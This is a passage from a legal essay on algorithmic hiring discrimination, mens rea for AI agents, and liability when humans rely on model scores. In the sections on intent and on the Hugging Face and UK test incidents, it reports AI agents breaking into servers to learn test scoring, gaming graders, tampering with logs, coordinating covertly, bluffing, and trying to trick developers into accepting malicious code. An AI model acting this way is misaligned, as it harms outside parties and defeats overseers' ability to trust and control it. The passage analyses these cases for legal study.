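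The employer might choose between two equally accurate models before using either. Take the gap model and the work-sample model from the disparate impact example, but suppose the groups are white and Black applicants instead of men and women. The gap model invites 50 white and 30 Black applicants, and the work-sample model invites 42 and 38. If the employer picks the work-sample model because of these figures, at least eight white applicants miss an interview they would have got under the gap model. The work-sample model would have given each of them the same score if that applicant had been Black with the same work sample, and changing one person's race would have been unlikely to change which model the employer chose.

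The racial pattern decided that choice, as it did in *Ricci*. But the New Haven firefighters had spent months preparing for an announced exam and had taken it, whereas no applicant has relied on a model that the employer never used. Ho and Xiang add that the Court did not object to the steps the exam's designers took in advance to reduce bias, which included oversampling minority firefighters when they studied the job. One can therefore read *Ricci* narrowly, as a case about discarding an exam after people have prepared for it and taken it.

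The timing makes no difference if a racial purpose is enough by itself to make a decision discriminatory. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ*, a challenge to a race-neutral admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that such a policy can be intentional discrimination if officials adopt it to change the school's racial make-up. The dissent is not precedent, but the Office of Legal Counsel also would count a neutral step taken to alter racial balance as discrimination against the group that loses places.

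Its opinion also treats the refusal of an equally effective alternative with less racial impact as grounds for inferring discrimination. An employer that adopts the work-sample model to reduce the disparity may be discriminating against white applicants, but if it knowingly keeps the gap model without a good reason, a court may infer that it is discriminating against Black applicants. The employer could avoid this problem by finding another reason to prefer the work-sample model, such as cost, but in this example the two models differ mainly in which applicants they invite.

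The Court gave a similar example in *Callais*. If a state's districting algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, that would support a strong inference of racial motive. A legislature can hardly avoid that inference without paying some attention to the racial effects of the maps it rejects. The same reasoning would help an employer that compares models before choosing one, though no court has to extend it that far.

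An employer is safer if its reason for changing the model does not depend on race. If a study of the disparity shows that career gaps do not predict performance, the employer can drop the penalty for them because it is useless. A white applicant might argue that race was still a motivating factor, which Title VII also forbids. He would not face a higher standard than a Black applicant, because the Supreme Court rejected special burdens for majority groups in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The employer could avoid damages by proving that it would have dropped the useless feature regardless of race.

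Reweighting the training data uses race more directly. Suppose that 60 of 100 white employees and 40 of 100 Black employees in the past records have good ratings. A common method gives each record the weight

(share of people in the racial group × share with that rating) / share with both.

The record of a Black employee with a good rating gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.25, and that of a white employee with a good rating gets (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3, or about 0.83. The 40 records of Black employees with good ratings now count as 50, and so do the 60 records of white employees with good ratings. Errors on records with higher weights count more during fitting, so features that merely separate the two groups do less to reduce the total error.

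A developer who reweights training data by race treats past employees' records differently, but those employees neither gain nor lose a job as a result. The finished model need not take race as an input, and two applicants with the same features get the same score. Ho and Xiang think methods that use race only in training look better legally, but doubt that this is enough. Banks and colleagues warn that a court following *Ricci* could see reweighting as discriminatory.

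Much should depend on why the ratings differed. If managers underrated Black employees, the weights partly repair bad data, and Kim argues that fixing problems with data is not disparate treatment. If the ratings were accurate, the weights may make the predictions worse in order to change who gets an interview, which is much closer to what the Office of Legal Counsel calls racial balancing. The same weights could be easy or hard to defend, so an employer should find out how reliable its ratings are before changing them.

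Setting a separate threshold for each race is the clearest case of a correction that is itself a decision because of race. If white applicants need a score of 5 and Black applicants need 4, a white applicant with 4.5 fails but would have passed if he were Black, so his race is a but-for cause of his rejection. Ho and Xiang compare separate thresholds to the admissions points in *Gratz* and to adjusting aptitude scores by race, which Congress banned in 1991.

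Treating groups differently can make a model more accurate. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that predicts performance from the number of elective computing courses on an applicant's transcript. Minority students took fewer of these courses because they felt alienated in them, so the number is a poor measure of their ability. A model without race as an input gives the courses the same weight for everyone and rejects good minority candidates. A model that includes race can give the courses less weight for minority applicants, which reduces both its errors and the disparity.

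It would also give two people with identical transcripts different scores because of their race. Kim sees strong arguments that some uses of race at the moment of prediction are not disparate treatment, but this use would have to overcome *Manhart*, which held that an accurate statistic about women did not excuse charging each woman more. A safer solution is to replace the course count with a test of programming skill that works equally well for everyone.

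Ana's employer could likewise get her an interview by lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 for women only, but the 1991 ban on different cut-offs applies to sex as well as race. If the employer lowered the threshold to 4 for everyone, Ana and the man who spent a year travelling would both get interviews.

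## Intent and mens rea when a system acts

Disparate impact law lets Ana sue without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. A prosecutor who charges fraud or hacking must prove mens rea, a culpable mental state, as most serious crimes require. Some civil claims, such as deceit, also depend on a mental state. Courts now have to apply these rules to AI agents, programs usually built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may send emails, write code and use other computers. If it misleads a customer or breaks into a server without being told to, a court has to decide whose mental state matters.

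### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The Model Penal Code has four mental states. Suppose an engineer runs a program that takes another company's website offline.

| Mental state | What a prosecutor must prove about the engineer |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Taking the site offline was her "conscious object" |
| Knowledge | She was aware that this was "practically certain" to happen |
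| Recklessness | She was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act |
| Negligence | She was unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it, and her failure was a gross departure from reasonable care |

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) compares purpose and knowledge with the English terms. Direct intent is roughly purpose, and oblique intent is roughly knowledge. A man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), an English jury may find that he intended their deaths.

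Motive is a person's further reason for acting, and it usually makes no difference to guilt. In an English case from 1960, a man offered a mayor a bribe to expose corruption, but he still intended to corrupt a public official as a means to that end. Discrimination law is unusual because a claimant often has to prove the employer's reason.

### Bathaee on opaque models

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that opaque models defeat the legal tests for both intent and causation. Spoofing illustrates the problem with intent. A trader spoofs by placing an order that he intends to cancel before anyone accepts it, usually to mislead other traders about demand. Honest traders also cancel orders routinely, so whether a cancelled order was a crime depends on what the trader intended when he placed it.

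Suppose a developer trains a trading program on market data to make money, and the program often places large orders and cancels them. The developer never thought about spoofing and can't tell from the program's weights why it cancels the orders. A prosecutor cannot prove that the developer intended anything illegal, and has no evidence to show a jury that the program itself intended anything.

For causation, courts generally limit liability to harm that a defendant could reasonably foresee. If even the developer cannot predict what the program will do, he can argue that nobody could have foreseen the spoofing. Bathaee proposed a sliding scale, in which courts would apply the ordinary tests where people supervise a model and can see how it works, and relax them as a company gives an opaque model more freedom. Carelessness in deploying or supervising the model could then be enough for liability.

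The argument about causation is the weaker half, because a defendant need not foresee exactly how harm will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that severely burned a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable. The developer of a trading program may likewise foresee that a program trained to make money will do so dishonestly, even if the developer cannot predict any particular order.

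### Objective standards for people

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, agree that today's AI programs do not have intentions the way people do. They worry that this could protect companies that use AI wherever liability depends on intent. They would therefore hold the people who design, deploy and use a program to objective standards. A court could presume that these people intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or make them strictly liable.

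Ayres and Balkin's best argument is about why the law requires proof of a mental state. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits does not stop people from discussing public affairs. A program has no such fear, so there is no reason to give it the same protection. Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that invents accusations to a defective product, and want the law to give everyone in the chain of production a reason to reduce the risk. For copyright, they would let a company rely on fair use if it had made enough effort to prevent infringement.

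A Georgia court decided a libel case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The complaint did not mention him. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. On fault, the court examined OpenAI's conduct and knowledge, not ChatGPT's mental state. Walters had not shown that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would, and OpenAI's knowledge that its model sometimes produces false statements was not enough. Because he was a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence of it. Ayres and Balkin's approach would have removed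 only the actual malice requirement, since Walters also lost under the ordinary objective standard of negligence.

Objective standards are harder to defend in criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. In the 1960s, English law adopted a similar test for murder but soon abandoned it, as Ashton recounts, after it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would have the same fault if a prosecutor used it against an engineer.

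### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can treat a program's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm claimed he was joking. The court enforced the contract because what mattered was how his words and conduct reasonably appeared to the buyer. Companies can commit crimes even though they have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. A court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as enforcing a contract, and attribute it to the company that deployed the agent.

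Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave in the ways from which courts infer intent. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the test environment kept producing faults, such as missing software and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent usually changed its approach after a failure and rarely just repeated the failed command. It never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of fault occurred together than when the faults were mild, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again with a new design.

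In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence, one instructed to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, and the agents proposed terms that nobody had suggested to them. They also bluffed, for example by claiming budget limits that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

Gervais and Nay accept that they ran controlled tests of only a few behaviours, that these tests do not represent all AI systems, and that the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. They offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but Claude Code's role is also a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

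The server experiment proves less than they suggest. The agent had only one goal, so it had little reason to adopt another, and persistence in an assigned task is not evidence of an intention to harm anyone. The bluffing would matter more to a court. A false budget limit helps only if the other side believes it, which suggests that the agent stated it to create that belief. But a language model might write such a sentence just because people in negotiations often do.

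Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors: the system's autonomy, its persistence, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the company uses it. Autonomy and persistence resemble evidence of intent. A system's opacity, or its use in a hospital, may be a reason to make the company pay for harm, but neither makes it more likely that the system intended the harm. A court that relied on those two factors would be imposing stricter liability, and its ruling would be clearer if it said so.

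In criminal law, Gervais and Nay would not attribute intent to the program, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They would instead prosecute people who deploy it recklessly.

Two other proposals from 2026 also use a system's behaviour as evidence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would use how far a system pursues goals as a stand-in for intent, what it predicts for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. They would then use a diagram of causes to trace the fault back to particular people. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The safety features are good evidence about the developer, who chose them, but the pursuit of goals is worse evidence about the user, who may have had no idea that the agent would produce the report this way.

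Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the five scores. They give a hypothetical contract-drafting program about 3.0, which falls in the second-highest of five levels, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve its key clauses. They say nobody has validated the test yet. Even a validated score would measure only how strongly a system pursues goals in general. A court needs to know whether the system intended a particular result, and even a system that scores 4 can cause some results by accident.

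### Could a system have the mental state itself?

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take seriously the possibility that a system could have the mental state a crime requires. They are concerned with cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no person had the required mental state. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that someone who intends a result guides her conduct towards it, which includes looking for means and adjusting when one fails. A program might do this without feelings. One could also say that a program knows a result is practically certain if it predicts the result and uses the prediction in choosing what to do.

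Abbott and Sarch's best argument that AI could be punished is that the law already punishes companies, which have no feelings, and convicts people of some offences without proof of a guilty mind. A program's lack of an inner life is therefore not a decisive objection by itself. But they conclude that the law should not punish AI, because doing so would require radical changes and might have serious drawbacks. They think modest changes to the crimes people can commit, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better.

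A system's mental state could still be useful evidence in a case against its owner. Ashton suggests that an accepted definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners to claim they did not know what their programs intended.

### Intended results and side effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. Someone intends to affect an outcome if she would not have acted as she did had her act made no difference to it. To make this precise, they use utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values each possible result. Let *u* be the utility, *a* the act that she chose, *a′* an alternative and O an outcome. Leaving out uncertainty, she intended to affect O by doing *a* if

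u(a) ≤ u(a′, with O as it would be after a).

In words, if she could have had O anyway, the alternative would have been at least as good.

Suppose an AI agent is taking a test that it will fail if it works honestly. If it breaks into another company's server, it will learn how the examiners score the test, and it will pass. The break-in will also crash the server for an afternoon, as the agent predicts. The agent assigns a value of 10 to passing and 0 to everything else, so the break-in is worth 10 and honest work is worth 0.

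| What the agent would get anyway | Value of honest work | Intended? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the scoring | 10 | Yes, as a means |
| A pass | 10 | Yes, as the goal |
| A crashed server | 0 | No |

The agent would still have reason to break in if the server were going to crash anyway, so the crash is a side effect. Under the Model Penal Code, a person in the agent's position would have crashed the server knowingly but not purposely. An English jury could find that the person intended the crash, because he knew it was virtually certain.

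Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a rule for people who have several reasons for an act. In their example, Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. Leaving aside the risk of prison, the bomb is worth 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb, and the same is true of Sibella. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither death. The added rule holds sets of outcomes fixed. If both deaths were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would also be worth 100 and he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both. Only the smallest set that passes the test counts, which stops the crashed server from being added to the knowledge of the scoring.

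Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a specific outcome mishandles luck. In their example, a program recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best possible result for the program, but the program cannot influence whether this happens. The definition implies that the program intended it anyway. Ward and colleagues count a result as intended only in situations where the program's choice affects it.

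In practice, the main difficulty is finding the utilities, because nobody can look them up in a trained model. The behavior its developers rewarded is an unreliable guide to them. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program ignored it and ran to the end.

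Ward and colleagues propose a test of intent that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the program then acts differently. When researchers put a coin directly in front of one program, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another version, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

They also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help instead. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user an ambulance.

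The test for intent can also go wrong, because adding words to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can change the model's response for other reasons. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the subject of the text more obvious. Under the test, however, the refusal would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives.

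The definition also covers too much. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so under this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition applies to a very broad range of systems and say it is more appropriate for those that behave more like rational agents.

Ashton holds that a system can have intent only if it has aims, plans and some way of predicting what its actions will cause, which excludes simple systems. Ana's scoring rule has none of these, so it intended nothing when it rejected her. For direct intent, Ashton requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause that result, and aimed at it. Ashton would also infer that the agent aimed at the result if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it. By that rule, the agent in the example directly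 intended to crash the server, because honest work would have left the server running. Ashton defends the rule on the ground that it reflects how courts infer intent from conduct, but the rule removes the distinction between purpose and knowledge.

### Whose mind counts

Even if an agent satisfies one of these definitions, nobody can sue or prosecute it. A court has to find the required mental state in a person or company, or attribute the agent's mental state to a person or company.

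In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to a programmer's knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program. B2C2's programmer had set a price for the program to use if it lost its market data. Nine months later, Quoine's systems failed and B2C2's program made trades at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

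The programs were deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. The majority therefore asked what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the program onward. Quoine lost because it could not prove that the programmer had expected people to accept his price only by mistake. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades.

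The majority's approach was workable because B2C2's programmer had written the rule and chosen the price himself, not because the program was deterministic. Ana's model is also deterministic, but the approach would not work for it because nobody chose the gap penalty of 0.25. It would be even harder to apply to a language model, since its developers do not write its sentences.

US courts also attribute employees' mental states to companies. In *New York Central* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had paid. In *Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew. UK law traditionally considered only the people who were a company's "directing mind". In 2023, Parliament added senior managers for economic crimes. All these rules start from what a human did or knew, so none of them attributes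 an AI agent's intention to the company.

The law on accomplices has a similar gap. Someone who deliberately uses a program to commit a crime is guilty in the ordinary way. But as Ashton points out, a person can be an accomplice only to a crime, and what a program does by itself isn't a crime.

A prosecutor would therefore probably concentrate on the decision to deploy the agent. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence accumulates about how agents behave, companies will find it harder to deny that they were aware of the risks. Scale matters too. Suppose a company knows that its agent does something illegal about once in 10,000 tasks. If it runs 50,000 tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one illegal act is

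1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%.

The company can be practically certain that some task will involve an illegal act, though it does not know which. It would probably be wrong to say that the company knowingly committed that crime, since we don't say that a car maker knowingly kills people because it knows some of its cars will be in fatal crashes. But the company is clearly aware of a risk, so to prove recklessness a prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, which depends on how bad the illegal acts are, what the tasks achieve, and how easily the company could have prevented the harm.

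Gervais and Nay also suggest that a company's failure to test an agent could support a finding of wilful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge. This argument will rarely succeed, because in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that skips a test because it is in a hurry may be careless or reckless, but a manager who cancels a test after an engineer warns her what it will show is much closer to wilful blindness.

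### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the tasks within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

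OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. METR inferred that their main motive was to find out how the scoring worked. The motive makes almost no difference to the basic hacking offence, because the federal computer crime statute covers a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information, whatever the person wants it for.

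If METR is right, the agents would probably not have broken into Hugging Face had they already understood the scoring. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, they therefore intended to learn how the scoring worked, and the break-in was their means. Days of coordinated work also make an accident implausible.

It is harder to say whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. If a person tampers with logs, a jury may infer that he knew it was wrong. For the agents, changing a log may have been just another way to get a better score. At least one agent refused to take part and described what another was doing as malicious. This suggests that others could have recognised the same thing, but not that they did. Noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake, so a court should be careful about treating the transcripts as a record of the agents' reasons.

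The motive might matter more if a court treated the agents like OpenAI's employees, as Gervais and Nay's approach suggests. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing their assigned work, but not for an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. OpenAI had assigned its agents the ExploitGym tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face to score well. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were not working for it when they cheated, because it wanted to find out what they could do and cheating made that impossible.

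California sued OpenAI in November without needing to settle these questions. The state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices, partly for failing to stop the attack and partly for deceiving the public about it (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*).

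These allegations correspond to different mental states. Foreseeability concerns what OpenAI should have expected, so it supports a finding of negligence. If people at OpenAI knew that the safeguards were inadequate, they may have been reckless, but they still did not know that the agents would attack Hugging Face. Smalley also reports an allegation that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents came before July, somebody at OpenAI was probably aware of the risk, but later incidents would prove little about what anyone knew when the test began.

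California may not have to prove recklessness or even negligence, because its unfair competition law generally does not require intent or fault. If the state relies on OpenAI's breach of another statute, that statute may require proof of a mental element. In practice, the suit is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend, because it focuses on the company's precautions and could succeed without a finding about what the agents intended.

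### The UK cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models' capabilities with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, two models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in tests that began on 26 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, many of which were reportedly attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. Nobody has identified any resulting harm.

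Suppose a researcher replays the scenario but tells the model that its target is a real developer unconnected to the test, and the model attacks just as often. When the researcher separately asks the model about such attacks, it answers that they would be harmful.

A person who carried on after learning that his victim was real would be at least reckless, and would have acted knowingly if harm was practically certain. The replay would be some evidence that the model was indifferent in the same way, but weaker evidence than for a person, because the model might not have believed what the researcher told it.

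The replay would not show that harm was the model's purpose. The researcher could test that by giving the model an easy way to finish its task without touching the developer's project. If the model then stopped attacking, the attack was probably only a means of finishing the task.

The model's separate answers would be even harder to use. The Model Penal Code requires awareness at the time of the act. If a burglar said on Monday that burglary is harmful, a jury can infer that he still knew this on Tuesday. A language model normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one, and a direct question may prompt a judgement it never made during the attack. The answers would show only that the model can recognise such an attack as harmful when asked. To prove knowledge, a lawyer would need evidence that the model recognised the harm during the attack, perhaps from what it wrote at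 the time or from its internal computation.

The people who ran the real tests can at least testify. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model was intentionally run without cyber safeguards. The institute could argue that the risk was justified because its job is to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it, and that nobody expected behaviour this bad. In a review of separate incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. That would help defend someone who ran the test in July, but not someone who repeated it in September with the same permissions.

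## Decisions shared between people and models

When a model scores job applicants, a recruiter often takes some step before the rejection email goes out, and the employer may then say that a person made the decision. Whether the recruiter's involvement changes the legal position depends on what she did with the score and on whether the legal test is about her motive or only about what caused the rejection.

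### Four ways to use a score of 4

Ana's employer could use her score in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | What happens to Ana's file | When the gap penalty is a but-for cause of her rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model decides alone | The program compares 4 with the threshold of 5 and rejects her | Always, since she scores 7 without it |
| The model screens, and a recruiter sees only those who pass | The recruiter never opens it | Always for her exclusion at this stage, though the recruiter might have turned her down later |
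| The model recommends, and a recruiter approves | The recruiter sees "4, do not invite" and confirms | If the recruiter would also have confirmed "7, invite" |
| A recruiter decides with the score as one input | The recruiter weighs the 4 against her own view of the CV | If a 7 would have changed her mind |

If a model screens out Ana's job application and a person then chooses from the remaining applicants, nobody chose to reject Ana. The causal chain behind her rejection is the same as if the model had decided alone. Screening is still easy to mistake for a human decision, because the employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired.

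The effect of human approval varies more. A recruiter who confirms every recommendation adds nothing to the causal chain. But suppose she reads each CV and would have rejected Ana anyway because she dislikes career gaps. The model's penalty for the gap and the recruiter's dislike of it were then each enough to reject Ana, so neither is a but-for cause, as with the missing certificate. The gap itself is still a but-for cause, because without it the model would have recommended Ana and the recruiter would have had no objection. Ana should therefore claim that she lost the interview because of the gap, without specifying whether the model's penalty or the recruiter's dislike was responsible.

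The model's score can also decide the outcome when it is only one input. Suppose the recruiter gives Ana's CV 5.5, after deducting points for the gap, and averages this with the model's 4. Ana fails with 4.75. If the model had given her 7, her average would have been 6.25 and she would have got an interview. The gap has counted against her twice, although the recruiter may regard the model's score as an independent second opinion.

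### *Staub* and the cat's paw

US courts already have a rule for cases in which one person's bias influences a decision made by someone else. They call it cat's paw liability, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist whose training took him away from work. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, told a colleague that she wanted to "get rid of him". She gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, by his account, did not exist. Her boss, who was also hostile to Staub's military duties, later reported that he had violated the terms of the warning. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, had no such hostility. She relied on the report, reviewed Staub's file and fired him. Staub sued, and a jury awarded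 him $57,640.

Under the statute protecting reservists, the test is whether military service was "a motivating factor in the employer's action". The US Supreme Court called the statute very similar to Title VII and held that an employer is liable if a supervisor does something out of hostility to an employee's military service, intends it to cause a dismissal or similar action, and thereby proximately causes that action.

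The hospital argued that only the motive of the person who actually made the decision should count. The Court replied that an employer could then protect itself by giving the power to fire to an isolated official who relies on files written by biased supervisors. It also refused to excuse the employer merely because the official had done her own investigation. If she takes the biased report into account, it may remain a cause of the dismissal unless she finds that the dismissal was "entirely justified" without it.

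### Where a model fits the rule

If an unbiased recruiter relies on Ana's score as Buck relied on the report, proximate cause is fairly easy to show. *Staub* requires "some direct relation" between the conduct and the injury, and a score that a recruiter reads just before rejecting someone meets that requirement. Using her own judgement or glancing at the CV does not break the connection.

Motive is hard to prove in Ana's case because the model has no hostility to mothers. Her lawyer could point to the managers who underrated the women in the training data, but they had never heard of Ana, so they were not trying to keep her out of a job. The Court said it is not enough that a dismissal was a foreseeable result of a biased report; the dismissal must have been the report's intended result. It thought it "a considerable stretch" to say that discrimination motivates a decision merely because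 the decision-maker unknowingly relied on a report prompted by discrimination. A biased rating of a different woman, years earlier, is even further removed from the decision about Ana.

The employer, however, does intend to reject people with low scores, so Ana might try to combine the managers' bias with that intention. The justices noted that agency law generally does not let a claimant combine one agent's malice with another agent's act. They acknowledged that *Bank of New England* supported the opposite view by letting jurors add together what different employees knew. They left the general question open because the statute's wording favoured the stricter view.

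Cat's paw liability therefore covers a developer on the employer's staff who adds the gap feature to keep mothers out. The developer has the motive and intends the rejections, and the model only carries them out. If the developer works for a software vendor, Ana would also have to show that the vendor acted as the employer's agent, as Mobley alleges Workday did. In the more common case, where nobody chose to penalize gaps, the rule does not clearly help her.

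Several proposals would close this gap. Under Eyer's but-for theory, a court would only need to ask whether Ana's sex caused the score and the score caused the rejection, without finding a biased individual. That removes the problem of motive but brings back the dispute about what else would change if her sex were different. Gervais and Nay would attribute a system's conduct to the company that deployed it. This might help if a language model had written that mothers lack commitment, but the rule that scored Ana contains no comparable statement to attribute to the company.

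Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Staub* suggests a more practical route. As the Federalist Society summarises it, he would hold an employer liable if the decision-maker "merely rubberstamps" a biased recommendation, or has notice that information may be biased and does not investigate. Applied to a model, this rule would cover an employer that learns its scores may reflect prejudiced ratings and keeps approving them. The rule resembles Ayres and Balkin's objective standards, and an employer could comply by checking where the ratings came from. But only one other justice joined the opinion, and Alito had human hostility in mind, so a court would have to extend his rule to cover unintentionally biased recommendations.

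### The SCHUFA judgment

EU data protection law's treatment of shared decisions does not depend on motive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are automatic refusal of online credit and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". On its face, this wording would let a company avoid the rule by having a person take the last step.

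The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a decision of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which facts it had used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

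The German court that referred the case saw that SCHUFA would then not have to explain the decision, because it had not made one, and that the lender could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Too low a score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

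If a vendor in Germany scored Ana and a recruiter nearly always followed the scores, the vendor would by the same reasoning have made an automated decision about her, even though the recruiter clicked the button. The vendor would need a legal basis, such as her explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. Under the UK's more recent Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is instead whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, which shifts attention from the vendor to the recruiter.

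The judgment does not make a score discriminatory, so Ana would still have to rely on equality law to claim discrimination. It also leaves "draws strongly" rather vague. Low scores nearly always precede refusals, which suggests that lenders draw strongly on them, but a careful lender who never looked at the scores might refuse most of the same people because they have unpaid debts. To find out how strongly a lender draws on a score, we need to know what she would have done without it.

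### Experiments on biased advice

Researchers can find this out, on average, by assigning advice at random. Wilson, Sim and colleagues did this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations across 1,526 scenarios. The researchers kept the CVs comparable in quality and used names and affinity-group memberships to indicate whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants' choices came with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group.

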